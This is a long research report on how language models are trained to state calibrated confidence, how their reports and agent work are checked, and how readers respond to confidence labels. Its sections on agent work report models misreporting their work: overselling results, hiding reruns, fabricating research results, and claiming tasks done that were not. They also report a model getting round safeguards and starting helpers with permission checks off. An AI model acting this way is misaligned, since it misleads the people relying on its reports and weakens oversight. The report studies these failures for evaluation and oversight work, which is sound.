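Tan and colleagues also found that a reward is safe if it meets two conditions: honest reporting must score highest for every p, and a right answer given with almost no confidence must score at least as high as a wrong one. RLCR's reward meets both, and in their tests, models trained with it stayed within about two points of the accuracy achieved with the ordinary reward. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee good training, though. Another reward that met them cut accuracy on the easiest problems of one mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

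Ma and colleagues argue that the goals of improving accuracy and reducing calibration error conflict during training. This is compatible with the derivation above, which concerns the best possible outcome, not how training reaches it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that accuracy and calibration improved together in both mathematics and code, so any conflict seems manageable.

### ConfTuner

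Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use a procedure that is simpler than reinforcement learning and trains only the confidence number. The model answers a question, and at the point where it would write a percentage, they read off the probability it gives to each number from 0 to 100. The loss is

Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

where qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i. If the answer is wrong, high numbers carry large penalties, and training shifts probability towards low ones. Nobody has to supply a "correct" confidence for each question. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model writes the number nearest its true chance of being right.

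Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA. Expected calibration error (ECE) on that set fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. The same training method can evidently leave one model well calibrated and another badly overconfident.

The researchers also asked the trained models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low instead of giving a percentage. These labels separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the percentages did, but better than labels from the untrained models or from models trained by two earlier methods. Training that used only numbers may therefore also help users who want labels.

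### Confidence in single claims

RLCR and ConfTuner give one confidence rating per answer, but a report needs a label on each claim. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried rating both whole answers and individual claims. Most of them worked at ByteDance Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's parent company.

Wu and colleagues started from the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues. Once a model has stated its confidence, software can keep the answer at every threshold up to that confidence and replace it with an abstention at higher thresholds. Wu and colleagues scaled the penalties so that no error loses more than one point, then averaged the reward over all thresholds. The result is 2cy − c², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is equivalent to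 RLCR's reward, so a model that learns to state its confidence honestly also learns to serve readers whatever threshold they choose.

Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 29% of BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. After training on mathematics, it solved 36% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 40% with the confidence reward. A smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.63 to 0.56 with the ordinary reward and to 0.18 with the confidence reward, which also brought AUROC to 0.90.

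For single claims, the model splits its solution into steps and rates each one. The training data show only whether the final answer is right, so the researchers had to combine the ratings into one number. Multiplying the ratings can hide overconfidence in individual steps. If a model gives 80% to each of ten steps in a wrong solution, the product is 11%, which is suitably low even though every rating is too high. Using the lowest rating instead forces the model to express its doubt by giving a particular step a low rating.

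The lowest-rating version did better on single claims, which GPT-5 judged for correctness. AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.79, and calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.26. However, its Brier score of 0.251 was slightly worse than the 0.249 it would have earned by stating the model's overall claim accuracy of 54% every time. The ratings were useful for choosing which steps to check first, but they were still too high to be read as the chance that a step was correct.

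### Obeying a threshold in the prompt

A reader might prefer to tell the model how sure it must be and see only the answers that qualify. Wu and colleagues tried to train a model directly to do this. They put a randomly chosen threshold t in each prompt and rewarded the model under the threshold rule, but it abstained at about the same rate whatever the threshold. It abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

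*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) offers an explanation and a remedy. The earlier attempt used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method that samples several replies to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

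If half the replies to a question are wrong and half are abstentions, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation erases the difference between confidence thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, an error scores −1 and an abstention scores 0. Subtracting the average gives −0.5 and +0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives −1 and +1. At a threshold of 0.9, an error scores −9 and an abstention still scores 0, but the same two steps again give −1 and +1. Only groups of replies that contain right answers, errors and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

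He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. But the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few questions with high thresholds could then dominate training. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds during training. Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best decision.

They trained two Qwen3 models on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, so the threshold had a real effect, but accuracy remained well short of the 90% requested.

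The next table compares the new method, RLEC, with ordinary training and with RLCR. For RLCR, software withheld each answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold, t. "Shortfall" is the average amount by which accuracy fell below the threshold. The score is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention.

| Model and training | Accuracy without abstaining | Shortfall | Score |
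|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 47.1% | 0.151 | 0.072 |
| 4B, RLCR | 46.4% | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| 4B, RLEC | 46.6% | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| 30B, ordinary | 52.3% | 0.130 | 0.088 |
| 30B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.092 | 0.146 |
| 30B, RLEC | 52.4% | 0.083 | 0.188 |

RLEC came closer to the requested accuracy at both model sizes, but RLCR scored better on the smaller model. RLEC can also respond to finer changes, since the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1. But RLCR lets the reader see the doubtful answers.

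### Too few examples of low confidence

Cacioli's experiment on Gemma 3 4B, the model that reported near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question, shows how this kind of training can fail. He registered his plan and success criteria in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and he used the number of correct answers to set the confidence it should learn to state for that question, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten.

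He wanted to avoid training on false answers, so he kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. Training on them lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could do well in training by reporting 95% confidence every time.

In a follow-up outside the registered plan, Cacioli used all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the same confidence figures shuffled among the questions stayed at chance. But the model now gave almost no confidence figures other than 5% and 95%. Its 95% answers were right 77% of the time and its 5% answers 22% of the time, so the two labels helped separate right answers from wrong ones, although the percentages themselves were misleading.

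Accuracy was again about 50%. The false answers in the new training data can't be the main reason for the drop, since accuracy had fallen just as far without them.

Wang and colleagues found a related problem when they applied reinforcement learning to larger models. Before training, three reasoning models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model produces, so a model that almost never writes 30% gets almost no chance to learn when 30% is right. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

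Their remedy is a short stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's result. If 60% of attempts succeed, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. The model sees an equal number of examples for each target value and imitates the reasoning only from right answers.

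With this extra stage, RLCR's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. Calibration also improved for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model to report its confidence as low, medium or high instead of as a percentage. On mathematics, this gave an ECE of 0.159 and an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.086 and 0.86 for percentages in steps of one. Three labels convey less detail than percentages, but they kept most of the model's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

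### New subjects

Users ask many kinds of questions that developers don't train models on. The table compares each model before and after this training, first on the kind of question it was trained on and then on other kinds.

| Method and model | Trained on | ECE on that subject | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
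| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B | HotpotQA | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Wu and colleagues' reward, Qwen3-4B (smoothed ECE) | Mathematics | 0.63 → 0.18 | 0.82 → 0.46 |
| RLCR with the extra stage, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 |

Training helped on other subjects in every row, so the models learned more than the pass rate of one question set. Most were still much less well calibrated on those subjects than on the one they had practised. Damani and colleagues also found that RLCR models could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question.

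Wu and colleagues call calibration a transferable skill, independent of factual knowledge. They base this on the test on SimpleQA's obscure facts, where the small model's calibration error of 0.46 was about the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the model answered only 6% of those questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 implies average confidence of roughly 50%. Its Brier score was 0.34, much worse than the 0.06 or so it would have scored by giving every answer 6% confidence. The model remained far too confident, although it had become better at ranking its answers, with AUROC up from 0.56 to 0.70.

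RLEC had similar trouble on a checked version of SimpleQA, where the 30-billion-parameter model missed the requested accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, almost the same as with ordinary training. The model abstained more often, which improved its score, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. An analyst who set a threshold of 0.9 and asked for an obscure growth rate would have little reason to trust the figure.

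All of this training needs questions with known answers. For claims like the agent's inference about the lost logins, a developer could build an answer key from faults that engineers later diagnosed, but that would take much longer than marking mathematics problems.

### Lost accuracy and unnecessary abstention

Training models to report confidence honestly need not reduce their accuracy much. RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics, and RLEC's models stayed within about half a point of ordinary training when they were not allowed to abstain. But accuracy can fall further on subjects outside the training. When Damani and colleagues added a brief stage of imitation before RLCR on mathematics, the model was better calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. They suspect that the imitation stage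 made the model forget some of what it had learned. Wang and colleagues used a more careful version of this stage, which did not cause the same loss.

Models can also abstain unnecessarily. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, studied this in models that answer from supplied documents. When they sampled more replies to questions on which a model had abstained, they found some that it usually answered correctly. Their training method therefore rewards "I don't know" more when the model's other attempts at the same question fail than when they succeed. It also penalises errors more heavily when the token probabilities are high. Across two models and three sets of questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 30.8% on average, but this measures token probabilities, not the confidence a reader would see.

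The results on competition mathematics count in RLEC's favour. As the threshold rose, the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones, and at low thresholds the model lost almost no right answers.

### Use by leading laboratories

These researchers trained models with at most 30 billion parameters, which anyone can download. It is an open question whether the largest developers train their commercial models this way. OpenAI researchers helped propose the threshold rule, but that isn't evidence that the company uses it.

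Some developers may train their models differently. On BeyondAIME, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, at 53% and 54%, but Wu and colleagues measured calibration errors of 0.16 for o4-mini and 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy can't explain that gap, but a reward for honest confidence or other differences in the models' training could.

Public documents on AI models seldom include calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports on recent releases from nine model families. Developers could publish calibration results from before and after post-training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

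## Long reports and agent work: overstated results and outside checks

The training experiments graded one answer, or one step of a solution, at a time. Analysts and developers more often receive a long report or a large set of code changes, and small error rates add up over that length. If a report makes 50 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is

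0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 8%. The reader should expect two or three false claims. At 99% per claim, the probability of a report without errors rises to about 61%. To reach 90%, each claim would need a probability of about 99.8%, which a scale of whole percentages can't even express.

Errors often share a cause, as with the premises about the old login module. When they do, more reports are free of errors than calculated for the same 95% average, and the rest contain more errors.

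The 95% figure is only an illustration. Someone qualified has to read all of a long work to measure its accuracy, so the evidence comes from the few cases where people had a reason to do that.

### Research write-ups that oversold the results

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave two models a research problem that humans had already solved (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recently published technique that neither model had seen.

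On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. The figure fell to 15% once the researchers allowed for Sol's slower training and excluded the part of the gain that came from breaking the task's rules. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, so a lucky score could be mistaken for progress. Even if a method is useless, when its scores are random and normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups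 also explained at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing methods the models had drawn on.

Unlike the invented growth rate for Italy, this failure was an omission. The transcripts show that both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, but the write-ups left this out. Owen and Bye leave open whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. They also note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reader could have checked each sentence, found support for it and still been misled. Confidence labels would not have revealed the omission, because they apply only to claims that are in the text.

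A third model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, but its write-up never mentioned the technique. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper. These examples all come from one very hard task, so they show how a write-up can mislead but are little evidence of how often that happens in routine work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also tested models on the routine work of Epoch's staff, grading the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, and checking a log would have confirmed it, but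 the inference about the models' abilities was mistaken and would have needed a separate, much lower confidence label.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six models, whose work was again graded by hand. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, the group's general measure of model ability.

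The 65% from October counts criteria, so it is not an accuracy rate. A false statement might make a model fail one criterion or none, and a cluttered chart loses marks even if every number is right. The score also depends on which tasks were included. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, which leaves the tasks that models still find hard.

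### Work reported as done

An agent's closing summary is often the only part of its work that anyone reads. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* distinguishes two ways a summary can mislead. In inflated completion, the agent reports a change, test or check that never happened. In an unsurfaced error, the agent claims success and leaves out something that failed. The agent that repaired the shop's login code would be inflating completion if it wrote "all tests pass" after running one test out of forty. If it ran all forty and three timed out, reporting only that the new test passed would leave an error unsurfaced.

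Developers publish some measurements of this in system cards, the documents they release about a model's tests and risks. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates depend on which sessions the developer chose and what it counted as dishonest, but a fourteenfold difference is unlikely to come from those choices alone. The rates are therefore a better guide to how the two models compare than to how many summaries will mislead a particular team.

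Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has finished a task. It is also less likely to hallucinate inputs, which means writing as if it had a file or tool that it lacks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, treats hallucinated inputs as a separate failure from getting facts wrong. On factual questions without sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. It was also less honest than recent Claude models when instructed to assert something false that it judged fairly harmless. A user therefore can't assume that a model that reports its progress honestly will also leave out a growth rate it doesn't have.

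The published evidence on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol consists mostly of incidents. Its system card acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", according to R&D World. Forkast describes one incident in which the model changed a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. Forkast also reports that Sol's summaries for users often played down or omitted cheating that the model had identified as such in its private reasoning. METR, an independent evaluator, detected so much cheating when testing Sol's abilities that it could not produce a usable result, according to R&D World.

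Incidents like these prove that the behaviour exists but don't show how often it occurs. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model got round a safeguard, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or started helper agents with permission checks switched off. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long agent session can contain hundreds. If the rate were 0.01% and the cases were spread independently, about 5% of sessions with 500 completions would contain at least one. The true share must be lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and such cases probably cluster, but a rate per session would be more useful to users.

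### Invented citations in court

Court records provide evidence from outside the laboratories, because opposing lawyers and judges have a reason to look up what a filing cites. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The best-known is Mata v. Avianca (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

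Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The numbers fell during the year:

| 2026 | Cases logged |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to about 23 November | 117 |

At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200, but the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, only about 700 decisions date from that period. The rest must be older decisions that were added late, and more decisions from the autumn will presumably be added later too.

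Part of the fall is still likely to be real, and it happened while more lawyers were using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin told Robert that he mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. Lawyers who have read about the fines may also check more before they file. The database can't show how much each explanation contributed, because it includes a case only when the model made an error and the person using it didn't catch it.

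Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, says he had expected better technology to solve the problem by now and was proved wrong. They are partly answering different questions. Two thousand cases is small compared with the number of filings courts receive, but each one took up an opponent's or a judge's time, and the count includes only those that somebody caught and a court then wrote about.

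The record also doesn't show who is most careless. Lee provisionally attributes 64% of his hundred UK entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear, and warns that these shares are not error rates. Comparing the groups would require knowing how many filings each wrote with AI. Lee's collection also includes suspected and disputed cases, and a single judgment can account for more than one entry.

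Access to real sources reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools predate the current models, so the rates may have fallen. A link beside a claim shows that the tool retrieved something, but the document may not support the claim.

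### Splitting a report into claims

A label can come from a check instead of from the model's stated confidence. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the text into claims that make sense on their own.
2. Search for evidence on each claim.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.
4. Assign the label and record what it rests on.

The first step, splitting the text into claims, is harder than it looks. Suppose the G7 memo contains the sentence "Italy grew by 0.7% last year, more slowly than Spain, which should worry its government." It makes two checkable claims, one about Italy's growth rate and one about the comparison with Spain, and adds an opinion that the government should worry. "Last year" depends on when the model wrote the memo, and "grew" presumably refers to output after inflation. If the splitter misinterprets either phrase,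 the checker will look up the wrong number and may mark a true claim false.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research method for this step. Claimify uses a language model to discard sentences, or parts of them, that contain nothing verifiable. If a remaining sentence is ambiguous, Claimify writes the intended meaning into the claim when the surrounding text makes it clear, and otherwise leaves the sentence out instead of guessing. It then breaks what remains into standalone claims. In the paper's tests, 99% of the extracted claims followed from their source sentences, and Claimify balanced keeping checkable content against dropping the rest better than earlier methods did.

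That 99% measures only how faithfully claims are extracted, so a faithfully extracted growth rate can still be false. To avoid misreading ambiguous text, Claimify also leaves out some vague sentences, which then never reach the checker. A report should mark these sentences as unchecked, or readers will take the missing flag for approval.

Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built Facts&Evidence, an interactive tool that breaks a text into claims and shows how credible each one appears. It explains the model's verdict and links to several sources of different kinds, so a reader can check the evidence and disagree. If two official releases support a figure and a blog contradicts it, for example, she can discount the blog. A single score for the whole text would hide that conflict. The verdicts still come from a language model, though, and can be wrong even when they are well explained.

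In the third step, much depends on what the checker tests. For a legal citation, the checker can ask whether the case exists, whether the quoted words appear in it, whether it supports the point, and whether the argument helps the client. Each question takes more work to answer than the one before, and a search of court records answers the first in seconds. Hicks describes AI's legal mistakes as covering this whole range.

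Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes an error that such a search would miss. In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer responsible acknowledged revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A check for fabricated quotations would then have found nothing wrong. UNC Law Library mentions a recently amended court rule that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The correction did not meet the second part of that requirement.

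After the evidence is collected, the fourth step can follow the earlier rules for HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW. A contradicted claim needs a correction, because a LOW label would leave a known error in the text. If the search finds nothing, the claim keeps its previous label, with a note of where the agent looked.

### Tests and logs as evidence for code

Agent work is easier to check than prose because the software that runs the agent can record every command and its result. The procedure in *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* begins by collecting every statement the agent made to the user about what it had done, what worked or what it had verified, including statements in documentation and in the notes attached to code changes. A checker then compares each statement with the record. For example, the record supports "All tests pass" only if it contains a test command that covered all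 the tests and finished without an error.

That comparison starts from the summary, so it finds inflated completion. Finding an unsurfaced error requires starting from the record and checking whether each failure, timeout and reverted change appears in the summary. In Epoch's experiment, Fable 5's reported scores were genuine, so checking them would have found no problem, but counting the training runs would have shown that there were many when the write-up suggested few. Most tools that check claims in prose have no equivalent of this second search, because there is no complete record of what a report could have mentioned.

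Passing tests can also be weak evidence, because an agent that writes both the code and the test may produce a test that can't fail. A developer can check this by running the new test on the old code, where it should fail if it detects the fault. A test that passes both before and after the change is no evidence that the repair worked. Running everything again on a clean copy of the project helps catch results that depend on a file or setting that exists only on the agent's machine.

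The agent's written reasoning is a less dependable source than its commands. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its extended reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The surrounding software can log the agent's commands without relying on the model's cooperation.

### What a checker's error rates imply

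Suppose an automatic checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 10 of 100 claims are false, it flags 9 of the false claims and 9 of the 90 true ones. Half of its 18 flags are wrong, and it misses one false claim.

Many people would call this checker "90% accurate" and expect nine flags in ten to be right. The share is so much lower because true claims greatly outnumber false ones, so a small error rate on the true claims produces as many flags as a high success rate on the false ones. If b is the share of claims that are false, the share of flags that are right is

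0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b))

The same checker therefore behaves quite differently on different material.

| False claims per 100 | Flags | Share of flags that are right | False claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.6 | 16% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 18 | 50% | 1 |
| 30 | 34 | 79% | 3 |

As models make fewer mistakes, a larger share of flags will be false alarms, even if the checker is as good as before. People who find that five flags in six are wrong may stop looking at them. When the writer is accurate, reducing false alarms can help more than catching the last few errors. If this checker flagged only 2% of true claims, about 83% of its flags would be right when 10 in every 100 claims are false.

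The trivia researchers found the same problem in their audit of claims about people, where they upheld only five of the 20 contradictions that Sonnet reported.

A checker can save a reader a lot of work even if half its flags are wrong. A reader who examines 18 flagged claims finds 9 of the 10 errors, whereas examining 18 claims at random would turn up about two on average.

The effect on the report with 50 claims is larger still. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, and the checker misses one false claim in ten, so 0.5% of claims are expected to be false and get through. If a person looks into every flag and resolves it correctly, the probability that the finished report has no false claims rises from 8% to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. That person would have to look into about seven flags, of which about two would be real errors. The calculation assumes that the checker's misses are independent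 and that it is as good on difficult claims as on easy ones. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true.

### When checks fail

Some claims have no source to check against. Nobody has published the reason a particular customer cancelled last month, and no search can prove that a technique is new. A failed search is also weaker evidence in some places than in others. Robert reports that Charlotin's coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. An American case that appears in no database is probably invented, but a decision from a court that publishes little may be real and not online. The report therefore needs separate wording for "not found", because a checker that treats it as "false" will wrongly flag true claims, and one that treats it as "not contradicted" will let invented claims through.

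Sources can also be wrong, or describe something slightly different from the claim being checked. Governments revise official growth rates, so a memo that matches the first release may conflict with the current one. The entry in the AI research log that marked "remote" as an error was based on a real web page, but that page only summarized the directive. Checking against an AI-written page is riskier still, because the page may contain the same kind of guess, and several sites may have copied it. Recording which document the checker used lets the next person find these mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them.

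Checking fails most seriously when the checker shares the writer's mistakes. In Mata v. Avianca, according to Charlotin, when first challenged, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had also generated these copies, which contained more bogus citations and provided no new evidence.

Automatic checkers can do the same less visibly. Suppose a checker usually catches 90% of false claims, but 4 of the 10 in a report are misconceptions that it shares and never catches. It catches 90% of the other six, or 5.4 on average, so 4.6 false claims get through instead of one. A developer who measured the checker on another model's errors would see a 90% catch rate, while the rate on this report is 54%. A second model from another company may help, but it probably learned from many of the same web pages and may repeat the same common errors.

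Information that the writer did not produce helps most. A checker that opens the official release for Italy, reads the figure for the right year and compares it with the memo does not need to have learned Italy's growth rate. It can still misread the table, but that mistake has little to do with the writer's, so the two are much less likely to coincide than the mistakes of two models working from memory.

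## Experiments with readers: what people do with confidence labels

Confidence labels don't help readers who ignore or misread them. Researchers have therefore shown people AI answers with and without expressions of doubt, and recorded what they believed, what they looked up and how often their final answers were right.

### What people infer from a model's explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's token probabilities with what people could tell from its prose. Each of 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

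With ordinary explanations, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, not far above chance. The models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with each step, and also with the length of the explanation. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, inspired more confidence than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An analyst who asks for a fuller justification of a growth rate may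 therefore become more confident in the figure without being better able to tell whether it is right.

The researchers then simulated an honest model by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the token probabilities. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across those experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help people who had no better one.

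### Hedged answers to medical questions

Expressions of doubt may be more useful when people can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four right. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

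| What people saw | Same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, compared with unhedged answers. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. First-person hedges also lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers, from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, and their willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91.

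The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong, and any benefit came from general caution. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If people always reacted this way, random hedges would help only when the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would lower people's accuracy by almost two percentage points. For a fairly accurate system, hedges need to appear mainly on wrong answers to help.

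The results also show why researchers should record what people do as well as ask them about it. Participants said they had used the linked sources for 64–72% of their answers, but they had clicked a link for only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

### High and low confidence on a chatbot's answer

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested labels much like HIGH and LOW on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that recommended starting the drug at 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

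Some people saw a high or low confidence label under the answer, in plain text or in a more prominent bubble. Others saw a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing extra.

Among people who saw some sign of confidence, answers marked high scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and answers marked low scored 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77, and wrong answers 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to correctness, so an uninformative label affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

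People trusted text labels most and percentages least, but the gap was small, and many formats did no better than showing nothing. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer had a detectable effect on trust.

Trust then fell by 0.57 points on average among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err towards low confidence, because people judge confident errors harshly. But high confidence had produced more favourable ratings beforehand, so the larger drop may partly reflect a higher starting point.

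The experiment measured opinions and did not record whether people checked anything. The researchers' interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29 suggest how a label might affect checking. Some thought confidence meant the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One said high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels, although people in the larger experiment trusted percentages least.

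In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, the most common way to verify an answer was to look up more information online, and asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common.

### What people understand by "likely"

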